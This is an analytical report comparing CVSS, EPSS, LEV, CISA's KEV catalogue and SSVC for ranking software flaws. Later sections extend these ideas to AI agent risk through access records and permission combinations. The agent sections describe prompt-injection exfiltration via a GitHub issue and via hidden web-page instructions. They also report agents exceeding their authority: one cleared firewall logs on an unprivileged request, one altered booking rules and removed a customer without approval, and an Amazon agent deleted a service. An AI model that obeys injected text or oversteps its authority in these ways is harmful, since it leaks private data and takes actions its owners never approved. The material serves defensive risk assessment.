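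The ranges for CVSS come from ties. In 2025, only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, and CISA later listed three of them. That left 1,678 of the 1,919 places to fill from 3,743 flaws that all scored exactly 9.8, six of which CISA later listed. Martinuz and Ceravolo took the oldest first, which caught two of the six, for a total of five. Depending on how the ties were broken, the total could have been anywhere from three to nine, and a random choice would have averaged 5.7. EPSS caught 16, more than CVSS could have caught under any tie-break.

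In early 2026 the result depended on how ties were broken. After the 169 flaws that scored above 9.8, 589 places were left for the 1,434 flaws that scored exactly 9.8. Taking the oldest first filled those places with flaws published by 11 February, so a flaw published on 11 March was left out only because of its date. Choosing among the tied flaws at random would have given CVSS 2.6 catches on average, slightly fewer than EPSS's 3. With only 11 cases, we can't learn much from either order about which method is better. Ties are a more general problem, because a team that works down a CVSS list is mostly following whatever sort order its software uses.

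EPSS has far fewer ties, with at most 19 flaws sharing the score at the cut-off. Its scores also change as new information arrives. A week after its publication in December 2025, CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 3.5%, and both methods selected it. By day 30, the NVD had supplied its own CVSS score of 8.8, which was too low for the CVSS list, while the flaw's EPSS score had risen to 64%. CISA listed the flaw in March.

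In that case, the CVSS results also depended heavily on scores from organisations other than the NVD, which supplied 76% of the CVSS scores in the 2025 group and 65% in the early 2026 group. When Martinuz and Ceravolo disabled those scores, the number of exploited flaws caught using CVSS fell from 5 to 1 in 2025 and from 4 to 0 in early 2026. Many flaws then had no usable score and dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

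More than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither selection. In 2025, patching every flaw in either selection would have meant patching 3,570 flaws and would have caught 19 of the 40 that CISA listed. Going further down the EPSS ranking alone did about as well, catching 20 among 3,837 flaws. In early 2026, though, the combined selections caught 5 among 1,381 flaws, while the longer EPSS selection caught only 3 among 1,515. Doubling the EPSS budget from 5% to 10% added four catches in 2025 and none in 2026.

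CISA's list is a narrow measure for judging EPSS. Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox* estimates that the list contains about 8.7% of exploited flaws. EPSS also forecasts exploitation attempts in the next 30 days, while the test here uses listings over the next 180 days. Attackers may well have tried to exploit some of the flaws counted here as wasted selections.

### Whether the scores rise too late

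The most damaging criticism of EPSS is that its scores rise only after the attacks are widely known. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) checked the EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then on CISA's list, using the scores from the start of each month before CISA listed them. Only 19.9% of the flaws had reached a score of 50% in any of those months, and 22.4% had no earlier score at all.

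Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, found similar results for 250 flaws that CISA listed between March 2023 and July 2024. Just before listing, more than two-thirds had EPSS scores below 36%. Among 57 recent flaws with CVSS scores of 9 or more, 42 had consistently low EPSS scores, mostly in single digits. Older flaws had higher EPSS scores, but not always because the model had predicted their exploitation. One flaw in Apache Flink had scored 90% for more than a year before its listing in May 2024, but researchers had reported extensive attacks on it from late 2020.

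CISA added 245 flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2025. Sergey Gordeychik, who heads the security company CyberOK, checked how many of them a team would have caught using fixed EPSS cut-offs. According to SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025), 17% had no EPSS score when CISA listed them. Patching every flaw scored at 1% or above would have caught about a third of the 245, and a 10% cut-off would have caught about a fifth. Nucleus Security, a vendor, studied 22 more recent additions in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* and found that the median score moved 121 times as much after listing as before.

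Some of that jump occurs because version 3 used presence on CISA's list as an input, which meant a listing alone could raise a flaw's score. Koscinski and colleagues also sampled scores only on the first day of each month, which exaggerates the gaps. If CISA listed a flaw within three weeks of its publication, there may have been no sampling date in between.

A better defence is that a ranking can work even when all the probabilities are low. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 10,000 flaws a 1% probability of being exploited and 100 other flaws a 50% probability. Attackers will exploit about 100 flaws in the large group and 50 in the small one. Two-thirds of the exploited flaws will have scored 1%, even though the probabilities were accurate. A team with time for 100 patches should still choose the small group, because that will stop about 50 attacks, compared with about one if it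 patches 100 flaws from the large group.

A team that can patch 5% of its flaws takes the 5% with the highest scores, however low those scores are. CVE-2025-68613 was in that group with a score of 3.5%. Counting how many exploited flaws had passed 50% is therefore a poor test of a ranking. Jacobs and colleagues arrived at the 36% cut-off that Parla uses because it gave the best balance of coverage and efficiency in their own test, so it isn't a natural boundary either.

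Using a ranking answers the complaint about low numbers better than the complaint about lateness. Martinuz and Ceravolo did use one, and EPSS still missed 24 of the 40 flaws in 2025. Lowering the cut-off soon adds a lot of patching, since Gordeychik found that a cut-off of 0.1% would mean patching nearly a quarter of the year's CVEs. A later paper, *UPS Meets Patch Queues* (Gordeychik, 2026), measured how often EPSS gave a warning before other public evidence made a patch urgent. At a cut-off of 30%, it did so for only 19% of 308 flaws, though the median lead of 21 days is enough time to patch.

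Scores can also change when attackers' behaviour hasn't. Someone once removed the attack module for Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, from the public toolkit Metasploit. Parla recounts that the flaw's score under EPSS version 2 fell by more than 30 points, then recovered about 25 days later when the module returned. New variants of the exploit kept appearing throughout. EPSS's developers advise that evidence of exploitation should override the score, so a team that already knows about attacks has little reason to wait for the score.

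### Estimating past exploitation

That advice works only if defenders know which flaws attackers have already used, and public lists are incomplete. To help fill the gap, NIST published a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) in May 2025. It uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that sensors have ever detected attacks on it (Mell and Spring, 2025, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*).

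They divide the time since the flaw's first score into 30-day windows and take the EPSS score from the first day of each. If the score is *e*, the chance of no exploitation in that window is 1 − *e*. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability that attackers have never used the flaw, and LEV is the remainder:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₙ)

If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score shrinks in proportion. One flaw in a WordPress plugin scored no higher than 16% in any of its 20 windows, and around 5% in most, but its LEV is 70%. Mell and Spring suggest giving each flaw the highest of three numbers: its current EPSS score, its LEV, and 100% if it is on a list of exploited flaws.

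The formula has a "greater than or equal" sign because Mell and Spring regard EPSS scores as minimums. The model doesn't take the sensors' past records as an input, so it underestimates the risk from a flaw that attackers have already started using. Mell and Spring argue that past attacks make further ones more likely because they show that the flaw is useful and that an attack on it works.

Combining monthly scores into a lifetime probability is less reliable than this suggests. Suppose 100 flaws each score 5% every month. If attackers pick five at random each month, about 64 will have been attacked after 20 months. If they use the same five every month, the total stays at five. EPSS would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, but LEV would be right only in the first. Attack records suggest that the second case is closer to reality, since nearly 8,000 flaws were under attack in a single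 month and only 12,243 over six and a half years.

That could explain why LEV gives such high totals for older flaws. In January 2025, LEV scores for the whole catalogue implied that attackers had exploited 14.6% of flaws, more than twice the 6.4% that the EPSS sensors had recorded by the end of 2022. Mell and Spring attribute the high figure partly to poorer scores from early versions of EPSS. For flaws published since March 2023, which have only version 3 scores, the total was 1.5%.

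They say LEV's margin of error is unknown, because testing it would require exploitation data that companies don't publish. When they compared LEV with CISA's list, even a cut-off of 10% picked out fewer than 60% of the listed flaws, and they conclude that LEV can't replace such lists. It is probably best used to suggest which unlisted flaws are worth a closer look.

### When AI speeds up the attacks

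EPSS learns from past attacks, which could become a poorer guide now that AI systems can find flaws and write exploits very quickly. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investor's newsletter, describes a campaign that began on 31 August 2026. One operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server with two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents wrote the exploits and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to the security company GreyNoise.

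Attackers may not have to wait for a flaw to be disclosed. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who found that his agents could track down an unpatched flaw from a rough idea of it. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying to exploit two flaws in the programming language PHP on Amazon's decoy servers four days before the official disclosure.

The wider figures are less clear. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026, which look very different from VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year. VulnCheck counts every flaw for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the period, 884 in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026. The shares below are calculated from the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

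| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

About 38% of these flaws were attacked within a month of publication in 2025, and about 39% in the first half of 2026. The share attacked by publication day fell. Rapid7's 71% doesn't necessarily conflict with these figures, because it comes from a later quarter and probably covers a narrower set of recent flaws. But VulnCheck's counts don't show a general collapse in the time available to defenders, at least up to June. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, concluded, however, that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

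EPSS is less useful for flaws that are exploited soon after publication, because there has been little time for the references, discussion or public exploit code it relies on to appear. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group, CISA had listed 70 flaws by the seventh day after publication, more than the 60 it listed over the next 180 days. A ranking made on day 7 would have been too late to help with those 70. Of the 22 that CISA listed between days 8 and 30, EPSS and CVSS each caught 10 at a 5% budget. EPSS's advantage in 2025 therefore came mainly from flaws that took longer to reach the list.

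AI could also weaken the patterns that the model relies on. Public exploit code has been a good warning sign partly because writing an exploit took skill, so most attackers waited for someone else's. If agents can write one in an afternoon, a lack of public code is less reassuring. Public code may also be a weaker warning sign than it was. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, up 16.5% on the year before, and much of the growth was AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploitation, points out that EPSS counts exploit code without testing whether it runs. Version 5 of EPSS is better at recognising exploit code, which may help.

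Other inputs should remain more useful for prediction. Making exploits easier to produce doesn't change which products are widely used or face the internet, and attackers will presumably keep preferring those. There is also little sign so far that flaws found by AI attract more attacks than others. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 1.3% of 1,061 such flaws, against 1.4% of CVEs overall, although many of the AI-found flaws are new and attackers have had less time to use them. A VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

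The print-server campaign began a month later. Martinuz and Ceravolo's last scores are from April 2026, and Empirical Security's test of version 5 is from May, so neither measures how well EPSS ranks flaws when attackers can work at that speed.

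## Lists of exploited flaws and decision trees

A security team can also prioritise flaws without a numerical score. It can work from a list of flaws that attackers have already used, or follow a decision tree, where the answers to a few fixed questions about each flaw determine what to do. CISA publishes the best-known list, the KEV catalogue, and the best-known decision tree, its own version of SSVC.

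### How a flaw gets onto the list

CISA started the catalogue in November 2021, along with a directive, *BOD 22-01*, requiring US civilian agencies to fix every flaw on it. The directive sets three conditions for listing a flaw. It must have a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) notes that published attack code alone is not enough.

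Most of the evidence comes from security companies, researchers and partner governments, and CISA's analysts also search public reports every day. If they aren't fully confident in a report, they leave the flaw off the list and make an internal note in case better evidence turns up. This keeps false entries rare but leaves some exploited flaws off the list. On 5 December 2026 the list had 1,814 entries with a due date, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

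An entry means that attackers have used the flaw at some point, though not necessarily that they are using it now. CISA adds old flaws whenever credible reports of attacks surface. GCVE, which compares such catalogues, puts the median gap between a flaw's publication and its listing by CISA at 246 days. Flaws that were already old when the catalogue began inflate that figure, and CISA listed a quarter of the entries within eight days of publication.

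The original directive gave agencies two weeks to fix flaws numbered in 2021 or later and six months for older ones. If an agency couldn't apply a fix in time, it had to take the system off its network. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Whether listed flaws get fixed faster

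Bitsight (2024), a security-rating company, found that organisations took 175 days to fix half of the listed flaws it detected on their systems, and 621 days to fix half of the unlisted ones. But listed flaws all have a known remedy and attackers have used them, so teams would probably have fixed many of them quickly even without the list. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* breaks the same research down by severity. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Many teams apparently still look at severity first and treat a listing as a reason to hurry with flaws they already considered serious.

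Bitsight also found that agencies bound by the directive were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. Everyone can read the list, so the difference suggests that the obligation matters, although agencies may differ from companies in other ways. Comparing changes over time reduces that problem a little. CISA reported that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that use its scanning service but don't have to follow the directive. CISA was assessing its own programme, but the larger fall at federal agencies is probably the best evidence that the directive sped up patching.

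The effect may be much smaller than Bitsight's medians suggest. In CISA's own comparison, listed flaws were fixed nine days faster on average, or 36 days faster if they faced the internet. Organisations in Bitsight's data fixed only 40% of listed flaws by the deadline. More recently, in the Verizon data described earlier, the median time to fix a listed flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. But the workload had grown sharply, as Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also notes, so the slowdown doesn't show that organisations had stopped taking the list seriously.

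### One flaw through CISA's decision tree

SSVC replaces the score with a series of questions. CISA's version has four, which Koscinski and colleagues describe as follows.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None; public attack code or a well-known method; active attacks |
| Automatable: can attackers automate every step from finding targets to breaking in? | No; yes |
| Technical impact: how much control does the attacker gain? | Partial; total |
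| Mission and well-being: how much do essential work and people's welfare depend on the system? | Low; medium; high |

The answers lead to one of four actions. Track means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle. Track* means the same, with closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. Act means involving senior leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

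For example, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October 2026 that two flaws in the programming language PHP could let attackers take over government web servers without a password. Attackers were already using the flaws, so exploitation is active. The attack is probably automatable because it needs no password. Technical impact is total. The last answer depends on the server. A server that hosts old press releases might rate low, while one that handles benefit claims would rate high.

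The Acrobat flaw that scored 7.8 under CVSS makes a useful comparison. Its impact is also total, but the victim has to open a file, so the answer on automation is no. If attackers were actively using both, CISA's tree would give these results:

| | Low mission impact | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaw | Attend | Act | Act |
| Acrobat flaw | Track | Attend | Act |

The four questions have 36 possible combinations of answers, and CISA had to decide what to do about each. An agency that disagrees with one decision can change it without affecting the other 35, whereas changing a value in the CVSS formula changes the score of every flaw with that answer. The tree also has a separate question about the one thing that only the system's owner knows, which CVSS covers only in optional metrics that many people skip.

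The decisions can still be wrong. People can disagree about whether an attack is automatable, just as they disagree about CVSS's scope metric. Information can also be missing, so FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, requires cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise.

### A tree of deadlines

In June 2026 CISA replaced the catalogue's fixed deadlines with a decision tree (CISA, 2026). The tree has agencies consider whether a flaw is in the catalogue, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations, which are condensed here.

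| | Unlisted, not exposed | Unlisted, exposed | Listed, not exposed | Listed, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not automatable, partial control | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not automatable, total control | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + investigation |
| Automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days + investigation | 3 days + investigation |

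The investigation is a check for signs that attackers have already broken in.

The table can encode judgements that CVSS's formula can't. For an unlisted flaw that is exposed but not automatable, going from partial to total control cuts the deadline from 60 days to 14. For an unlisted flaw that is automatable but not exposed, the same change leaves the deadline as it is. CVSS adds impact to exploitability, so if scope is unchanged, a given rise in impact adds the same number of points however easy the attack is, until the score reaches 10.

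The new rules also depend less on the list. An exposed server with the PHP flaws would have had a three-day deadline even before CISA listed them, if their details were public. Listing them adds only the investigation. Inside Privacy notes that deadlines change with the facts, so taking a system off the public internet can extend the deadline. For an unlisted flaw of this kind, the deadline would go from three days to 60.

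CISA analysed one large agency and found that 1% of its flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects frequent three-day deadlines and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no patch. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start following the deadlines, so there are no results yet.

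### Four systems on the same 600 flaws

Koscinski and colleagues used CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index to rate 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. This Exploitability Index is a research tool, not Microsoft's index of the same name, and uses a flaw's description and the product's history to estimate how likely the flaw is to be exploited. SSVC's question about mission impact has no general answer, so they ran SSVC three times, assuming low, medium and high impact.

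They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two systems always put a flaw in the same class and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. The researchers conclude that the systems share no model of risk and that how urgent a flaw appears depends on which system a team uses.

Much of that result comes from how they defined the classes. To compare two numerical systems, they cut each scale into ten equal bands and checked whether a flaw fell in the same band on both. Suppose CVSS and EPSS rank ten flaws in the same order, with CVSS scores from 5 to 9.8 and EPSS scores from 0.1% to 9%. Every EPSS score is in the lowest band and no CVSS score is, so kappa is 0 even though the rankings are identical. In the study's data, CVSS did have a weak to moderate rank correlation with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index.

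The workload results are more useful. A team that patched everything in the three highest bands that contained any flaws would patch more than half of the 600 flaws under CVSS or the Exploitability Index, but only 4 under EPSS. With mission impact set to medium, SSVC put 8 flaws in Act, 13 in Act or Attend, and 37 in its top three classes.

CISA had listed 13 of the 600 flaws as exploited. CVSS gave 12 of them a score of 7 or more, but it did the same for hundreds of others. Only one of the 13 was among EPSS's four. SSVC with medium impact put exactly those 13 in its top two classes, but the assessors had used CISA's list to answer the question about exploitation. SSVC was therefore sorting flaws by known exploitation, which EPSS was trying to predict.

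Five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Four unrelated lists of 100 drawn from 600 flaws would share fewer than one on average, but ties made some of the lists much longer. CVSS's top 20 alone contained 198 flaws. Allowing for ties, chance would produce an overlap of two or three, so five is weak evidence of some agreement.

### When disagreement is a fault

CVSS measures how severe a flaw is and EPSS estimates how likely it is to be exploited, so a flaw can reasonably score high on one and low on the other. A team would gain nothing from using both scores if they always agreed.

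Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) provide a rough test of this explanation in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*. They reconstructed the network behind the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid and collected 659 records of flaws in its software. They compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a threat score from Lockheed Martin, which employs some of the paper's authors. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two systems put flaws in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

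Systems that measure similar things mostly agreed. The correlation between CVSS versions 2 and 3 was 0.86 for exploitability and 0.82 for impact. EPSS and IronMiner, which both estimate exploitation, had a correlation of 0.77. Both correlated only moderately with CVSS. But EPSS and IronMiner are not fully independent, because Lockheed Martin trained IronMiner to predict which flaws are on CISA's list, and some versions of EPSS have used that list as an input.

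SSVC correlated only weakly with the others. It put 621 of the 659 records (94%) in Track, which left them tied. With so many ties, a strong rank correlation is hard to achieve even if the few flaws SSVC ranked higher were the right ones.

When scores disagree, sometimes at least one of them is wrong. EPSS and the Exploitability Index both estimate how likely a flaw is to be exploited, but Koscinski and colleagues found that the two rankings agree only weakly, so at least one must be badly wrong about many flaws. Likewise, if two assessors give the same flaw different CVSS scores, at least one of them has made a mistake.

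Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining the systems. One of their formulas, which they present as an untested rule of thumb, multiplies CVSS by a factor for the SSVC class and by 1 + EPSS. A flaw with a CVSS score of 8 in the Attend class gets 6.4 if the probability of exploitation is 0.1% and 9.6 if it is 50%, so a 500-fold increase in likelihood raises the priority by only half. Koscinski and colleagues warn against merging scores at all and recommend that organisations interpret them using what they know about their own systems.

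A high CVSS score is a reason to ask what would happen if attackers used the flaw, but it doesn't show that they will. A high EPSS score justifies early patching if the software matters to the organisation. CISA's list is a good reason to patch the flaws on it promptly, but not to delay patching others. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) points out that such a catalogue contains what its maintainer observed and chose to publish, and that federal agencies' needs shape CISA's choices. In May 2025 VulnCheck, which runs a rival list, claimed to list 173% more exploited flaws than CISA and to report them 27 days sooner on average. An SSVC class justifies an action only as far as its owner can defend the answers behind it, and it doesn't rank flaws within the class.

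### Incident lists and trees for agents

An organisation could keep a similar list of agent deployments with confirmed incidents and require a review of each by a set date. Each entry would need to name the parts involved, such as the model version, tool connection or set of permissions. Deployments are nearly unique, so if an entry named only the deployment, people running other deployments could not tell whether they had the same problem.

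CISA's requirement for a clear remedy would be a mistake in a list of agents, because it would exclude problems that nobody knows how to fix. The organisation can still narrow the permissions of an agent with such a problem or switch it off, much as CISA told agencies to disconnect systems they couldn't patch.

The list would also need a strict definition of an incident. In the first measurement for *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, 40% of the exploitation dates came from one data collector counting entries in a public archive of attack code as exploitation. An agent list that mixed test failures with real harm would have a similar problem, since the most heavily tested deployments would look the most dangerous. Even with a good definition, deployments with detailed logs would appear more often than unmonitored ones.

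A decision tree could cover even deployments with no recorded incident. Its branches might depend on whether the agent or one sharing its parts has had an incident, whether outsiders can send it content, whether it acts without approval, and whether it can do anything irreversible. The actions might be routine checks, a review this quarter, a review within two weeks, or immediate restriction followed by a review. The purchasing agent from the first section would probably be restricted immediately and then reviewed, whereas a score could only have moved it up or down the queue. This fits the earlier finding that capping the agent's spending was worth more per hour than investigating it.

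A tree can also require restrictions on any agent that acts without approval and can do irreversible damage, like the Amazon agent that deleted a service, even if no outsider can reach it. But a tree doesn't rank deployments within a class. If it put just 1% of the Pentagon's first 103,000 agents in the top class, reviewers would have 1,030 unranked deployments.

A problem gets onto a list of past incidents only after it has harmed someone. That is tolerable when failures are frequent and small, because the early ones do little damage and help reviewers anticipate the rest. It works badly for rare, severe failures. Suppose each of 1,000 deployments has an independent 0.1% chance of a disastrous failure each year. The organisation should expect about one disaster a year, almost always in a deployment that wasn't on the list.

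## Access: what an agent can reach and change

To prevent an agent's first serious failure, reviewers need facts that are available before anything goes wrong. Access, meaning the systems, data and credentials an agent can reach and the actions it can take, is probably the easiest of these to state precisely. It mostly affects *H*, the size of the harm, because an agent can't misdirect payments if it can't make them. It also affects *p*, the probability of harm, because some kinds of access let outsiders steer the agent.

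### What to record

A list of tools covers only part of an agent's access. A fuller record for a purchasing agent, like the one in the first section, might look like this.

| Part of access | What to record | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Functions the agent can call | Search contracts, create orders, pay invoices, send email |
| Credentials | Accounts and keys, and whose authority they carry | A finance account that several teams share |
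| Data | What it can read, and how sensitive that is | Contracts, prices, bank details |
| Write rights | What it can create, change or delete | Orders, payments, supplier records |
| Outbound channels | How information can leave the organisation | Email, suppliers' websites |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo an action, and how soon | Staff can cancel an order within a day but may never recover a payment |

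A single permission, such as "send email", can cover both a note to a colleague and a message that gives a stranger the whole customer database. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats permissions as names for interfaces and separately describes each effect by its action, resource, recipients and amount. For ranking agents, the worst effect a permission allows matters more than its name.

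Reversibility can matter even when the stakes look trivial. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, cited a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval. It could not undo the removal. The same kind of write access could do far more damage in a hospital's booking system.

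### Declared, effective and used access

An agent's declared access is what its configuration or register entry lists. Its used access is what the logs show it doing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines effective access as every operation on every resource that the agent can cause its deployment to perform, including through any credential or tool server within its reach.

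Their main example is a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting service GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The user gives the assistant an older type of access token, which works in every repository, or code project, that the user can open. Their scenario has 50 such repositories. Suppose the owner registered the assistant to summarise open issues in one repository, and last month's logs show it reading issues in two.

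| | Repositories | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Declared access | 1 | 2, both read-only |
| Effective access | 50, including 48 private ones | About 40, of which 16 can write |
| Used access | 2 | 2, both read-only |

The register entry covers two combinations of tool and repository, while the token allows about 2,000. A ranking should use effective access, because an attacker or a confused agent can use anything the token permits. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences that restrict agents' tool calls, points out that the privileges that matter are those that harmless runs never use, so they don't appear in any log. Logs are still worth comparing with the register, and in this case they show that either the entry is out of date or the assistant is going beyond its purpose.

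Effective access is often much broader than used access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a Microsoft analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Those figures cover ordinary accounts and scripts, but agents often work through the same accounts.

Effective access is also the hardest of the three to measure. An organisation can count the credentials it issued, but a tool server may hold others that nobody recorded. People can also use an agent's access by giving it instructions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and cyber agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere in the file system. Someone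 outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs, and it does both. A record of access should therefore include who can instruct the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

Measuring which access an agent has used requires logs that identify the agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly separate agents' activity from people's. If an agent works through an employee's account, its log entries may look just like that employee's.

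### Why combinations matter more than counts

Some permissions are fairly safe apart and dangerous together, so a simple score that adds a point for each tool or permission works badly. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

The danger comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. Language models can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from instructions in a web page or an email. In an attack on GitHub's MCP server, the attacker posts an issue in a public repository. The agent reads it while summarising issues, follows the hidden instructions, opens the user's private repositories, and publishes their contents in a public pull request (a proposed code change). The agent has permission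 to take each of these steps. The attack would fail if the agent couldn't read the public issue, couldn't open the private repositories, or couldn't publish.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

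An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's version, so the rule also covers a hijacked agent that deletes records or buys something without leaking any data.

The limit applies to a session because a model can still use what it has already read after losing access to the source. Parkinson and colleagues propose software that tracks these properties for the whole session and makes extra permissions more expensive as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination already present, the software multiplies the cost by

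1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1 with none of the three properties, 1.5 with one and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the software refuses the request. The costs are meant to steer an agent, not to estimate harm, and the researchers haven't tested the system on real agents. But unlike addition, the formula reflects that the last property matters far more than the first.

### A read-only agent that can leak data

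Suppose a company gives its staff a research assistant that can read internal documents and open web pages but can't edit files, send email or run code. A reviewer who checks each permission separately would find little to worry about, because the web pages are public, the documents stay where they are, and the agent has no write rights.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Simply adding these up would give the research assistant a score of 2, less than an agent with a single permission to write to a test folder. (They deliberately leave confidentiality out of the weights and handle it through the combination rule.)

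Suppose an employee asks the assistant to compare the company's salaries with published figures, and one of the web pages contains hidden instructions. The instructions tell the assistant to take the salaries from the internal file, add them to the end of a web address, and open that address. The attacker's server receives the request and records the salaries. The assistant has sent out private data even though it only reads files and web pages. Willison notes that any web request can carry stolen information this way, including a request to load an image. A link can also carry it if the user clicks it.

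The assistant therefore has all three ingredients, and "read-only" describes only its access to files. Meta suggests one remedy in its example of a travel assistant, which may open web addresses that trusted sources return but not ones it constructed itself. Another option is to do the web research in a separate session that never sees internal documents. Either change could reduce the risk a lot without changing the number of tools.

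The combination test has limits as a way to rank deployments. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes, and the Amazon agent that deleted a service did so without any untrusted input. Many useful agents, including an ordinary email assistant, will have all three properties, so the test may put too many deployments in the top group. It can also miss combinations spread across several agents. If one agent reads the web and passes its notes to another that holds private data, neither looks dangerous alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on this kind of aggregation among the main unsolved problems. For ranking, it is safer to assess agents together if they exchange information.

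### A standard record and its scores

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a similar record of what an agent can do. The record covers the agent's owner and purpose, its model and prompts, each tool's permissions and side effects, memory and data sources, credentials, approval rules, links to other agents, and logs. A formula then combines six inputs into a score out of 100: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, lasting memory, and weak governance.

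Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 open-source agents, such as AutoGPT and OpenHands. Seven fell in the quadrant for high autonomy and powerful tools, which they treat as a signal to review an agent first. At that rate, a team with 1,000 similar deployments would have over 500 in its top group. The score separated the agents only a little better. It has five labels, from Low to Critical, but one agent was rated High, none was rated Low or Critical, and the other 12 shared the remaining two labels.

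Dutta and Moharir also made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their software detected all 33 and correctly identified the type of each. This is useful but not surprising, because the software compares two versions of a structured file and every change was an edit to that file. If someone gave the agent a broader token without updating the record, the software would find no difference.

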